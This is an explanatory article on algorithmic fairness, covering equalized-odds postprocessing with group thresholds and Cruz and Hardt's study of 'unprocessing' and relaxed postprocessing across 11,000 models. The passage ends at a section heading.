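# Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness: Cruz and Hardt's comparison of fairness methods

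## The 2016 method of group thresholds and the theory behind it

Algorithmic fairness is the part of machine learning that studies how automated decisions about loans, bail or medical care affect different groups of people. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) asked whether the many methods proposed since 2016 for equalizing a model's error rates across groups improve on the simple method that came first. That method takes a finished model and gives each group its own cutoff. They trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets (data in rows and columns). At every level of disparity between groups, separate cutoffs on the most accurate model matched or beat everything else they tested. Moritz Hardt co-authored both this study and the 2016 method.

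### Equal error rates in lending

A lender has to decide on an application before knowing whether the applicant will repay. Many lenders use a score that is higher when repayment looks more likely, and approve everyone who scores above some threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) worked through this case with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850. A person counted as defaulting if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly use a cutoff of 620 for their best interest rates, which corresponds to a default rate of 18% by this broad definition.

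Two rates describe the effect of such a threshold. The true positive rate is the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is its approval rate among those who would default. Lowering the threshold raises both. Either rate can differ between protected groups, which are defined by an attribute, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. In the credit data, the groups were Asian, white, Hispanic and black. With a single threshold of 620, black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than their white or Asian counterparts.

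Hardt and his co-authors proposed a criterion that rules this out, called equalized odds. It requires the prediction to be independent of the group given the true outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that every group must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Cruz and Hardt also call the criterion error rate parity. It does not require equal approval rates. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, give the example of a population in which women repay more often than men. A lender there may approve women more often, as long as men and women who would repay face the same chance of refusal.

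Demographic parity is a separate criterion that requires equal approval rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues objected to it for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the approval rates match. And if repayment rates differ between groups, it rules out a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay, which equalized odds always allows. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker version of equalized odds, called equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

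Some criteria cost the lender much more profit than others. Suppose the lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of repaying, so that a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a missed loan to someone who would have repaid. The lender earns the most by setting each group's threshold purely for profit. One threshold for everybody earns 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

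Researchers classify techniques for meeting such criteria by where they intervene. Preprocessing changes the data before training, for instance by relabeling some examples. Inprocessing changes the training algorithm, usually by adding the fairness criterion to the quantity it optimizes. Postprocessing adjusts the output of a trained model. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications and found that 212 used inprocessing, 123 used preprocessing and 56 used postprocessing, with 70 using more than one.

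Postprocessing takes very little computation and works on any model that produces scores. Whoever applies it needs only the scores, the groups and the outcomes, not the underlying features. However, they must know each person's group when making a decision, because the group determines the threshold.

### How strict postprocessing works

The 2016 method starts from a score trained without regard to fairness and looks for the decision rule with the lowest expected loss that satisfies equalized odds exactly.

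Each group's ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. It runs from (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, to (1, 1), where the lender approves everyone. The curve follows the diagonal if the score carries no information and bends toward the top left if the score predicts well.

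Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point on this plot. With one fixed threshold per group, this is possible only where the curves cross, which may be only at the two useless corners. The lender can reach more points by randomizing. If it flips a weighted coin to choose between two thresholds, the group's rates fall on the straight line between those thresholds' points on the curve. These lines fill the curve's convex hull, so the lender can reach any point in it for that group.

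The points that all groups can reach are the overlap of their hulls. Within the overlap the method picks the point with the least expected loss, which is

loss = (cost of a false positive) × P(Y = 0) × FPR + (cost of a false negative) × P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR),

where Y is the outcome, FPR and TPR are the two rates, and P(Y = 1) is the share of people who repay. The loss falls as one moves up or to the left, so the best point always lies on the upper-left edge of the overlap. Hardt and colleagues find it with a simple numerical search. Finding the best rule when the groups' rates may differ a little takes a linear program, which Cruz and Hardt supplied later.

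Each group then has to reach the chosen point. In an invented example, the best common point has a false positive rate of 0.20 and a true positive rate of 0.60. The score predicts repayment less well for group B, whose curve passes through this point at a threshold of 640. Group A's curve passes above it. At a threshold of 720, group A's false positive rate is 0.04 and its true positive rate is 0.48. At 560, they are 0.68 and 0.96. The lender approves everyone in group A above 720, refuses everyone below 560, and approves those in between with probability one quarter. Group A's false positive rate is then 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.20, and its true positive rate is 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.60.

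The arithmetic also shows why the lender loses profit: it deliberately serves group A less well than it could, because group B's curve sets the limit. In the credit data, equalized odds gave up a fifth of the maximum profit because the lender must classify everyone as poorly as the group that the score predicts worst. Hardt and his co-authors regard this as a useful incentive, since the lender can recover the money by gathering better data on that group. The coin flips are harder to accept, because two applicants from the same group with the same score can get different answers. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved that equalized odds cannot be achieved without randomness except under restrictive conditions on the data, and they too were uneasy about chance deciding high-stakes cases.

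### What the theory guarantees

Hardt and colleagues proved that, given a good enough score, setting group thresholds after training does no worse than changing the training itself.

The ideal score is the Bayes optimal score, the true probability of the outcome given all the features X and the group A:

R\*(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

Their Proposition 5.2 covers any constraint that depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction. Equalized odds is one such constraint, as is its relaxed form, which lets the rates of any two groups differ by up to a fixed slack. For any such constraint and any loss function, some classifier that uses only R\* and the group is optimal among all classifiers that satisfy the constraint, including those with full access to the features.

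The proof starts with any classifier that satisfies the constraint and constructs one that has the same loss and error rates but uses only the score and the group. For each person, the new classifier ignores their actual features, randomly draws the features of someone with the same group and the same Bayes optimal score R\*, and applies the original classifier to those. Because the outcome is binary and R\* is the exact probability of a positive outcome, the features hold no further information about the outcome once the score is known. The swap therefore preserves the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction, which determines the loss and the error rates.

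Nobody has the Bayes optimal score for real data, though, so the result that matters more in practice is the one for imperfect scores. This is Theorem 5.6 of the full manuscript, which Cruz and Hardt cite as Theorem 4.5, its number in the conference version. It covers strict equalized odds and a bounded loss. If R is the imperfect score, the best classifier that postprocessing can get from R satisfies

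loss ≤ (lowest loss under equalized odds) + 2√2 × d(R, R\*),

where d is the conditional Kolmogorov distance between the two scores. To compute it with two groups, split the population into four cells by group and true outcome. In each cell, and for each possible threshold, compare the share of people above the threshold under R with the share above it under R\*. The distance is the largest gap that turns up anywhere.

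The proof uses the fact that those shares are the coordinates of the ROC curves. If the distance is d, no point on a group's curve moves by more than √2 × d when R replaces R\*. Each group's hull under R therefore contains a point near the optimal common point under R\*. These points may differ between the groups, but a line from one of them to the corner (0, 0) and a line from the other to (1, 1) cross at a point that lies in both hulls, no more than 2d from the optimum. Because the loss is linear in the two rates, a small distance on the plot produces a small difference in loss, and this step contributes the last factor of √2.

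The guarantee is loose. A distance of 0.01 allows almost three percentage points of extra error, and a distance above about 0.35 allows more than 100, which guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the joint distribution is known, but in practice it has to be estimated from a sample. And it compares postprocessing only with other classifiers that satisfy equalized odds, all of which may be poor if the features are weak predictors of the outcome.

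### A case where correction fails

Woodworth and colleagues, including Nathan Srebro, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, constructed an example to show how badly the two-stage approach can perform. It has a binary outcome Y, a binary group A and one binary feature X. Half the population has Y = 1. With the parameter ε set to 0.1, A equals Y for 90% of people and X equals Y for 80%, and A and X are independent given Y.

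A classifier trained purely for accuracy on this population outputs A and ignores X, because group membership is the better predictor. Its error is 0.1, but it violates equalized odds as badly as possible, since it approves everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0. A correction after training has to work with an output that is the same for everybody within a group. That output cannot separate those who will repay from those who will not, so each group's hull shrinks to the diagonal. No point on the diagonal has a lower error than a constant answer, whose error is 0.5. The classifier that outputs X has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds with an error of only 0.2. A method that imposed the constraint during training could have found it.

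This looks like a refutation of the 2016 theory, but the correction here began from a binary output, and the theory is about scores. Bayes' rule gives the Bayes optimal scores for the four kinds of people in the example:

| Group A | Feature X | Share of population | Bayes optimal score | Most accurate decision | Decision with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 0.973 | 1 | 1 |
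| 1 | 0 | 13% | 0.692 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 13% | 0.308 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 0.027 | 0 | 0 |

A single threshold of 0.5 turns these scores into the output A and loses the difference between 0.973 and 0.692. Postprocessing the scores themselves preserves that difference. A threshold of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0 reproduces X exactly, with its error of 0.2, and by Proposition 5.2 no classifier that satisfies equalized odds can have a lower error on this population. Tang and Zhang make the same distinction in general terms. They find that correcting a binary prediction amounts to inprocessing with unnecessary extra constraints, so it can at best match inprocessing, while correcting the Bayes optimal score is optimal. They describe the two results as complementary.

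In practice, this means keeping the scores, which most modern classifiers produce anyway. But that does not solve the problem in Woodworth and colleagues' second example. Learning from a finite sample requires restricting the class of models, and this restriction can itself make later correction work poorly. The example uses the same population but allows only linear scores that use a single feature. Training with squared loss, which normally pushes a score toward the true probabilities, now gives 0.8A + 0.1. This is a proper score and the best in its class, but it takes only one value within each group. Correcting it leaves a constant with a squared loss of 0.25, while a score in the same class that uses X satisfies equalized odds with a loss of 0.16. Capping the total size of a linear model's weights, a common safeguard against overfitting, can cause the same failure. Woodworth and colleagues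 concluded that, in general, training itself has to account for fairness.

Postprocessing fails in both examples because the score has lost the differences between people within a group. The distance in Theorem 5.6 is a rather crude measure of this. The classifier that outputs A is at distance 1, the maximum, from the Bayes optimal score. But adding 0.001 to each of the four scores in the table raises the distance from 0 to 0.8, although the same two thresholds still recover X. Cruz and Hardt summarize the theorem as a statement about scores that are close to optimal in squared loss, which is not quite its condition, since the shifted scores are still close in that sense. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, later proved a bound for their own postprocessing algorithm that depends on the average absolute gap between the learned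 and the optimal estimates, so a tiny shift has little effect on the bound. They add that the loss becomes more sensitive to errors in the score as the permitted disparity shrinks.

Nobody can use a theorem of this kind to decide whether to postprocess on a given dataset, because the true probabilities are unknown and the distance between them and a trained score can't be measured. Cruz and Hardt suspected that this distance is small on tabular data. Gradient boosting, which builds a predictor out of many small decision trees, probably comes close to the Bayes optimal score there, in which case the counterexamples, which they call "clever", would seldom matter. Woodworth and colleagues had good reason for the opposite worry, since every real model comes from a restricted class and a finite sample. Testing whether real scores are good enough requires an experiment that compares postprocessing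 with methods that intervene earlier, on the same data and at the same level of disparity.

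## Unprocessing and relaxed postprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted earlier comparisons between postprocessing and other fairness methods. Researchers compared methods at different levels of disparity and used base models of different quality.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Most preprocessing and inprocessing methods shrink the gap in error rates between groups without closing it entirely, and some let the user choose how large a gap to allow. But researchers tended to run postprocessing in its strict 2016 form, which allows no gap.

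Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). Their inprocessing method repeatedly trains a classifier and raises the penalty on whichever fairness constraints it violates, then returns a random mixture of all the trained classifiers. The constraints have adjustable slack, so the method can produce a range of tradeoffs between accuracy and disparity. They compared this range with the single tradeoff produced by postprocessing that removed all disparity on the training data.

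Such a mismatch can determine which method appears more accurate. In a conference talk, Cruz and Hardt showed a model that was 80.1% accurate when unconstrained and 77.6% accurate under strict equalized odds. When they allowed a constraint violation of 0.05, meaning that no two groups differed by more than five percentage points in either error rate, its accuracy was 79.9%. A rival with 79% accuracy and a violation of 0.05 would appear to beat strict postprocessing by 1.4 points, but would lose by 0.9 points to postprocessing relaxed to the same violation.

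Cruz and Hardt trace the habit mainly to software. A simple search finds the best classifier under exact equality, but the relaxed problem is harder, and the popular packages did not solve it. One of these, the open-source Python library Fairlearn, implements the 2016 method in its ThresholdOptimizer. Its developers warn in the user guide that meeting a criterion exactly often lowers accuracy significantly. Their example predicts hospital readmission for patients with diabetes, under equalized odds across racial groups. To match the group that the model predicts worst, the tool has a 0.445 probability of disregarding an Asian patient's score and making a random prediction instead, compared with 0.071 for a white patient.

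In June 2023 Cruz offered Fairlearn code for a relaxed version, in a draft contribution on GitHub titled "WIP: threshold optimizer with relaxed fairness constraint fulfillment". Fairlearn has accepted a tolerance for simpler criteria, such as demographic parity, since version 0.13.0, but as of November 2026 it did not support one for equalized odds. Researchers still use the tool, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate postprocessing.

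The other error is to compare methods that use different base models. If a new inprocessing method for gradient boosting is compared with postprocessing applied to logistic regression, the new method may do better only because gradient boosting predicts better, with or without a fairness constraint. Choosing base models of the same type helps. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) did this for its postprocessing baseline, although that baseline still enforced equalized odds without slack. But two models of the same type can still differ in quality, depending on their settings and how much computation went into them. And when a method changes the data or the training procedure, it is not obvious which ordinary model is its counterpart.

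### Postprocessing with slack

Strict equalized odds puts every group at the same pair of error rates, so the search is for one point on a plane. With slack r, each group g has its own false positive rate FPR(g) and true positive rate TPR(g), and these have to be close to those of the other groups. Cruz and Hardt choose all the points at once. They minimize the same expected loss as the strict method, but FPR and TPR are now the rates for the whole population. They write ℓ(1,0) for the cost of a false positive and ℓ(0,1) for the cost of a false negative. The solution has to meet three conditions:

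- Each point (FPR(g), TPR(g)) lies inside the convex hull of that group's ROC curve.
- For every pair of groups a and b, |FPR(a) − FPR(b)| ≤ r and |TPR(a) − TPR(b)| ≤ r.
- The overall rates are weighted averages of the group rates. The weights for FPR are the groups' shares of all actual negatives, and those for TPR are their shares of all actual positives.

This is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve quickly. The objective and the limits on differences between rates are all linear in the rates. A finite sample produces only finitely many points on a score's ROC curve, so the curve's hull is a polygon, and a few linear inequalities describe its inside. Hardt and colleagues had treated the hull as a general curved region, which is why they used a numerical search instead. With four groups, there are eight rates to choose and 24 inequalities that keep the groups' rates within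 r of each other.

Cruz released a free Python implementation, *Error-Parity*, in January 2024 (Cruz, 2024). According to its PyPI page, *Achieve error-rate parity between protected groups for any predictor*, the package computes each group's ROC curve and hull, solves the program, and then finds thresholds, randomized if necessary, that put each group at its chosen point. The user can replace equalized odds with equal opportunity, equal false positive rates or demographic parity, or limit the sum of the two gaps instead of the larger one. The documentation, *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer* by Social Foundations of Computation, also lists separate settings for the two error costs. To trace the whole tradeoff for a model, the user solves the program repeatedly, for instance raising r in steps of 0.01. The model needs to score the data only once, and as Cruz noted on GitHub, scoring is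 the only step whose running time grows with the size of the dataset.

In a small invented example that can be solved by hand, groups a and b are equally large, and half of each group are actual positives. Group a's best point is (0.1, 0.7), a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.7. Group b's is (0.2, 0.6). Each hull has two other corners, at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both kinds of error count equally, so a group's accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × (TPR − FPR).

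| Slack r | Point for group a | Point for group b | Accuracy in a | Accuracy in b | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | (0.10, 0.70) | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.750 |
| 0.05 | (0.15, 0.65) | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| 0 | (0.20, 0.60) | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |

The two groups' best points differ by 0.1 in each rate, so a slack r of 0.1 or more does not reduce accuracy. With a smaller slack, TPR − FPR for group a can exceed that for group b by at most 2r, and group b's maximum is 0.4. The optimum therefore keeps group b at its best point and moves group a toward that point, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.70 + r/2.

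Strict equality lowers group a's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 and leaves group b's at 0.70. To achieve it, the decision maker has to ignore the scores of a randomly chosen third of group a and label 40% of those people positive. Fairlearn's developers point out that philosophers use the term "leveling down" for such a result, in which the better-off group loses and nobody gains. At r = 0.05, the decision maker ignores the scores of only a sixth of the group.

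Slack can help more than it does here. In the example from the talk, a slack of 0.05 recovered 2.3 of the 2.5 percentage points lost to strict equality. Cruz and Hardt also show a case in which the same slack removes the need for randomization. How much slack helps depends on the shapes of the groups' curves, so one cannot tell from the strict result alone how good a relaxed classifier would be.

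### Unprocessing a constrained model

Slack lets researchers compare classifiers at the same disparity, but they still need to decide which base model to postprocess. Cruz and Hardt use the fairness-constrained model produced by the competing method. This model usually computes a score before it makes a decision, and they apply new thresholds to that score.

Cruz and Hardt write π_r(f) for the classifier that minimizes loss over group thresholds on the scores of model f, with slack r. Unprocessing is the case π_∞(f), in which the groups' error rates may differ by any amount. In the two-group example, unprocessing the strict classifier returns group a to (0.1, 0.7) and restores the accuracy of 0.750. A model trained under a constraint has no earlier, unconstrained version, so unprocessing constructs one from its scores. It can't restore information lost in training, so if a preprocessing method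 has removed useful signals from the data, the unprocessed model will still predict poorly.

The paper illustrates the comparison with a diagram that plots accuracy against constraint violation. The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from the paper. Model A is unconstrained and has an accuracy of 0.80 and a violation of 0.30. Postprocessing it with r = 0.02 gives Ã, which has an accuracy of 0.76. A rival method produces model B, which has an accuracy of 0.77 and a violation of 0.10. None of the three models is better than another on both measures, and someone who saw only Ã and B might attribute B's higher accuracy to the rival method.

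Unprocessing B gives B\*, with an accuracy of, say, 0.78 and a violation of 0.28. A and B\* are both unconstrained, so a researcher can compare their accuracies directly, and in this example A's scores are better. The researcher can also compare the two models under the same constraint by postprocessing B's scores with r = 0.02 and comparing the result with Ã. If B\* had been more accurate than A, the rival method would have found better scores, and the researcher would postprocess those instead.

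Postprocessing B's scores with r = 0.10, B's own violation, gives a classifier, π_0.10(B), that can be compared with B itself. B usually applies one threshold to everyone's score. The optimization includes that threshold among its options, so π_0.10(B) cannot have a higher loss than B on the data used to set the thresholds, though results on new data may differ slightly. A fairness method that produces scores can therefore have a real advantage over postprocessing only if its scores suit the constraint better than those of the best ordinary model.

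### Why unprocessing barely changes an ordinary model

A model trained without a fairness constraint should already be close to its own unprocessed version. The reason is calibration within groups, which means that among the people in a group who receive score s, a fraction s have the outcome. Cruz and Hardt prove that for such a score, the threshold with the lowest loss is the same in every group:

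t\* = ℓ(1,0) / (ℓ(1,0) + ℓ(0,1)).

If both errors cost the same, t\* is 0.5. For a lender that breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment, it is 0.82.

The proof writes the loss in a group as a function of its threshold t. Let p(u) be the density of scores in the group. People who score above t are labeled positive, and by calibration a fraction 1 − u of those with score u are false positives. Among people below t, a fraction u are false negatives. The group's expected loss is therefore

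L(t) = ℓ(1,0) ∫ₜ¹ (1 − u) p(u) du + ℓ(0,1) ∫₀ᵗ u p(u) du,

and its derivative is

L′(t) = p(t) × [ℓ(0,1) × t − ℓ(1,0) × (1 − t)].

The derivative depends on the group only through the factor p(t), which is never negative. For every group, the bracket is negative below t\*, zero at t\* and positive above it. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the loss up to t\* and increases it beyond t\*.

Ordinary training tends to produce such calibration without anyone asking for it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, define the calibration gap as the average absolute difference between a person's score and the actual rate of the outcome among people with the same score and group. For squared loss they prove that

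calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss),

where the excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of the Bayes optimal score. An excess of 0.0001 guarantees an average gap of at most 0.04, while an excess of 0.01 guarantees only 0.4, which is of little use. The guarantee for a single group weakens as the group gets smaller. With an excess of 0.0001, the bound for a group that makes up 5% of the population is about 0.09.

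In experiments on census income data and on pretrial defendants in Broward County, Florida, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary scores were fairly close to calibrated, even when the model did not use the group attribute. They also proved that when the groups' outcome rates differ, a score close to the Bayes optimum must generally violate a score-based version of equalized odds. So the training that brings a model close to its unprocessed version also tends to leave it with a large disparity.

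When outcome rates differ between groups, a fairness constraint during training works against calibration because it pushes the scores toward values at which a single threshold produces similar error rates in every group. Group-specific thresholds can then lower the loss, often substantially, so unprocessing changes these models much more than it changes models trained without the constraint.

### The assumption under test

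Cruz and Hardt select the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and then postprocess its scores to every level of disparity. This finds the best classifier at each level only if the models keep the same ranking as the slack r shrinks. In their notation, if π_∞(A) is at least as good as π_∞(B), then π_r(A) must be at least as good as π_r(B) for every r.

Proposition 5.2 of Hardt and colleagues guarantees that no other model can outperform the Bayes optimal score at any r. No theorem guarantees that an imperfect model that outperforms another at one value of r will do so at every other value.

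The assumption can fail in a population that Woodworth and colleagues constructed, where group membership A matches the outcome for 90% of people and a feature X matches it for 80%. One model uses A as its score and another uses X. Unprocessing the first gives an accuracy of 0.9. Unprocessing the second also gives 0.9, because group-specific thresholds can ignore X and decide by group alone. If the assumption held, the two models would therefore be equally accurate at every r.

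Under strict equalized odds, the score A has an accuracy of 0.5 and the score X has an accuracy of 0.8. Solving the linear program for this population gives an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.4r for A and 0.8 + 0.1r for X. At r = 0.5 these are 0.70 and 0.85, and they are equal only at r = 1, where the constraint has no effect.

Unprocessed accuracy gives no information about the scores in this population. Thresholds that ignore the score always reach an accuracy of 0.9, and no classifier can exceed it, so a random score would also tie with A and X. Unprocessed accuracy depends only on differences between people that change the most accurate decision. Under equalized odds, differences within a group matter even when everyone in the group falls on the same side of the unconstrained threshold.

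Real datasets are seldom this extreme. Group membership rarely determines the best decision for everyone, and a model that is more accurate overall usually also ranks people better within each group. Only experiments can show whether that is enough to keep the models in the same order at every r.

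## The experiments and what they found

Cruz and Hardt ran the same experiment in 11 scenarios. In each, they trained 1,000 models, found the one with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, and tested whether group thresholds on its scores could match all the other models at every level of disparity.

### Learners and fairness methods

The models came from four standard learners: gradient boosting, random forests (which average many decision trees), neural networks and logistic regression. Cruz and Hardt trained each learner on its own and also combined it with fairness methods, of which they tested five:

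- **Learned fair representations** (preprocessing) describes each person as a mixture of a few prototypes, which it chooses so that the description predicts the outcome but hides the group.
- **Correlation remover** (preprocessing) subtracts from each feature the part that a linear model can predict from the group.
- **Exponentiated gradient** (inprocessing) is the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which returns a random mixture of classifiers.
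- **Grid search** (inprocessing) comes from the same paper. It trains one model for each of many fixed penalty settings and keeps the one with the best tradeoff.
- **FairGBM** (inprocessing), which Cruz co-authored, builds the fairness constraint into gradient boosting by replacing the error rates with smooth approximations.

The two preprocessing methods and exponentiated gradient work with all four learners, grid search works with all except neural networks, and FairGBM works only with gradient boosting. That makes 16 combinations, or 20 counting the four learners used without a fairness method.

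Cruz and Hardt trained each combination 50 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters, such as the number of trees in a forest. These settings alone can greatly change a model's disparity, so a single run could misrepresent a method. The random search also let them indirectly test another approach to fairness, in which developers tune the hyperparameters of ordinary models until the disparity is acceptable.

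Cruz and Hardt tested only methods with ready-to-use open-source code, which most published methods lack. They tested five methods, while the survey by Hort and colleagues covers 341 publications. The paper's claim covers only the methods they could feasibly evaluate, so an untested method might do better.

### The data

Five of the six datasets come from folktables, a Python package that turns the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey into prediction tasks. Cruz and Hardt used the 2018 survey. The best-known task, ACSIncome, is a replacement for UCI Adult, an older income dataset that researchers have long used to compare fairness methods. According to Fairlearn's documentation, ACSIncome has 1,664,500 rows and UCI Adult has 48,842 rows of data from 1994.

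Race was the protected attribute throughout. The main experiment used the four largest groups in the data: White, Black, Asian and Other. A second experiment repeated all five tasks with only the White and Black groups. The eleventh scenario used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which records Americans' use of health care.

Cruz and Hardt chose not to use two popular benchmarks. COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants, has serious measurement problems. German Credit has only 1,000 rows from the 1970s, and its encoding makes each person's sex impossible to recover.

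The large, recent datasets make the measurements precise, but the evidence is less varied than it would be from 11 unrelated scenarios. Ten of the 11 use data from the same survey and year, so they share many respondents and features.

### The procedure

For each census task, the experiment had five steps:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess every model on a validation set, which is another 20% of the data.
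3. Select m\*, the classifier with the highest validation accuracy after unprocessing. Its disparity plays no part in the choice.
4. Postprocess the scores behind m\* on the validation set, raising the slack r from 0 to m\*'s own constraint violation in steps of 0.01.
5. Measure the accuracy and violation of these postprocessed classifiers, and of all 1,000 original models, on the remaining 20% of the data.

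One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and constraint violation and better on at least one of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of classifiers that no other classifier dominates. Cruz and Hardt hypothesized that the postprocessed versions of m\* would form this frontier, with no original model beyond it.

The procedure helped the rival models because Cruz and Hardt fixed m\* and its thresholds before they used the test data, while any of the 1,000 original models could beat the frontier on that data, even by luck. But it also helped postprocessing, because m\* was the best of all 1,000 models, including those trained with rival methods, while each rival combination had only its own 50 models.

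Group thresholds always use race when a decision is made, so it also matters whether the models could use it as an input. The paper mentions race among the demographic features in the census data but does not specify whether the models received it. The authors' software, error-parity, has a demonstration notebook called *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)*. Its data-preparation function can exclude race from the model's inputs but appears to include it by default.

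If the study kept race as an input, ordinary and inprocessed models could use the same information as the group thresholds, so the comparison was even in this respect. If it removed race, the thresholds used information that the other models lacked when making decisions, and part of any advantage could come from that. This matters less for the choice of m\*, because unprocessing gives every model thresholds that depend on race.

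### The main result

In all 11 scenarios, postprocessing the scores behind m\* dominated or matched every other model within 95% confidence intervals. None of the 11,000 models was a counterexample. The accuracy of m\* on the five main tasks, before any fairness constraint, was as follows:

| Task | Rows (millions) | Outcome to predict | Accuracy of m\* | How the underlying model was trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
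| ACSIncome | 1.6 | Income | 0.821 | Gradient boosting |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 1.1 | Public health insurance | 0.808 | Gradient boosting |
| ACSTravelTime | 1.4 | Commuting time | 0.713 | Gradient boosting with correlation remover |
| ACSMobility | 0.6 | Change of address | 0.770 | Gradient boosting with grid search |
| ACSEmployment | 2.3 | Employment | 0.831 | Gradient boosting with correlation remover |

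The experiment gives good evidence that the rival methods have no sizable advantage over group thresholds, but it doesn't establish that group thresholds are more accurate than the best of them. Near the frontier, many models on every dataset matched postprocessing to within the confidence interval, and the unprocessed accuracy of these models was close to that of m\*. On their institute's website, Cruz and Hardt describe group thresholds as the method that "works best", which is a stronger claim than "dominated or matched".

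The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, which resamples the test data many times and recalculates the results. They account for chance in which people ended up in the test set, but not for variation from retraining the same models.

The preprocessing methods did worst among the fairness methods. They could reduce disparity, but they lost a lot of accuracy in doing so. Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best, and neither was consistently better than the other.

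### What low disparity cost

On ACSIncome with four groups, m\* had a constraint violation of 0.38. The paper plots the accuracy that remains as the violation shrinks but gives no numbers for m\* at low violations.

The notebook from error-parity gives figures for an ordinary random forest on the same task and groups. With a single threshold, the forest was 80.21% accurate on the test data and had a violation of 0.355. Group thresholds with a slack of 0.05 reduced the violation to 0.081 and the accuracy to 79.90%. This removed more than three quarters of the disparity and added about three mistakes per 1,000 people. The true increase in mistakes may be slightly smaller, because the notebook picks the single threshold on the test data itself, which inflates the unconstrained model's accuracy.

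On the validation data, the solution had a true positive rate of 70.2% for the White and Asian groups and 65.2% for the Black and Other groups, so it used the whole five-point allowance. On the test data, the violation was three points above the allowance. Some drift is expected because the violation with four groups is the largest of 12 gaps, and the smallest group had only 12,570 people in the validation set, while the largest had 259,521. Anyone who must keep the disparity below a fixed limit on new data should therefore choose a slack smaller than that limit.

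Getting rid of the last few points of disparity can cost much more, as it did in the example from Cruz and Hardt's talk.

### Where the best scores came from

In the same talk, Cruz and Hardt summed up their advice as "Take the best unconstrained model available" and optimize over group thresholds. But on three of the five main tasks, the scores behind m\* came from a model trained with a fairness method. Each of these models was unconstrained only in the sense that unprocessing had removed the constraint's effect on its decisions.

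Cruz and Hardt anticipated this. In their reading, a fairness method that produces m\* has helped by finding more accurate scores, which anyone can then adjust to the disparity they want. They suggest that extra computation is one reason a fairness method can produce m\*. Every combination got 50 runs, but a run of exponentiated gradient trains many models and combines them, which usually makes predictions more stable and more accurate.

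The explanation suits an earlier version of the paper better than the final one. In the earlier version, fairness methods were behind m\* on all five tasks, and each time the method was exponentiated gradient or grid search, the two most expensive. In the final version, the correlation remover was behind m\* on ACSTravelTime and ACSEmployment, and it takes about as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, to within an order of magnitude. (One caption in the final paper credits grid search for ACSEmployment instead.)

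The number of models of each kind may explain as much. In each scenario, only 50 of the 300 gradient boosting models were trained without a fairness method. If the fairness methods had no effect on the quality of the scores, one of these ordinary models would come first about one time in six. Ordinary models came first on two of the five tasks. This explanation would also help explain how the correlation remover could do poorly as a fairness method and still supply the best scores twice, because many models were nearly tied and small differences decided which one came first.

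The margins between the top models seem to have been small. In the earlier version, a random forest with grid search came first on ACSMobility, narrowly ahead of gradient boosting with exponentiated gradient. The difference in validation accuracy was not statistically significant, and the two models had similar frontiers after postprocessing.

Still, the results on the three tasks support a narrower conclusion than the advice from the talk. They are evidence that a developer can set the level of disparity after training, however the model was trained. They only indirectly support the claim that a developer who never tries a fairness method will do equally well, because the paper does not report how far the best ordinary model fell short of m\* on those tasks.

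The methods differ much more clearly in training time. Exponentiated gradient and grid search took one to two orders of magnitude longer than plain gradient boosting. The preprocessing methods stayed within the same order of magnitude as plain gradient boosting, and FairGBM added relatively little time. Postprocessing also added little, since solving the linear program usually takes a few seconds. In the error-parity notebook, the solver itself took less than half a millisecond.

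The whole study used 20,526 CPU hours, or about two weeks on a 64-core machine. The median job took 10 minutes and the average job 112, because a minority of slow fairness methods took up most of the computing time. Cruz and Hardt gave each combination the same number of runs, so the slow methods received far more computation than ordinary training did and still did not beat group thresholds. With equal computing time, Cruz and Hardt could have tried many more settings for ordinary gradient boosting.

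### Whether constrained training changes the scores

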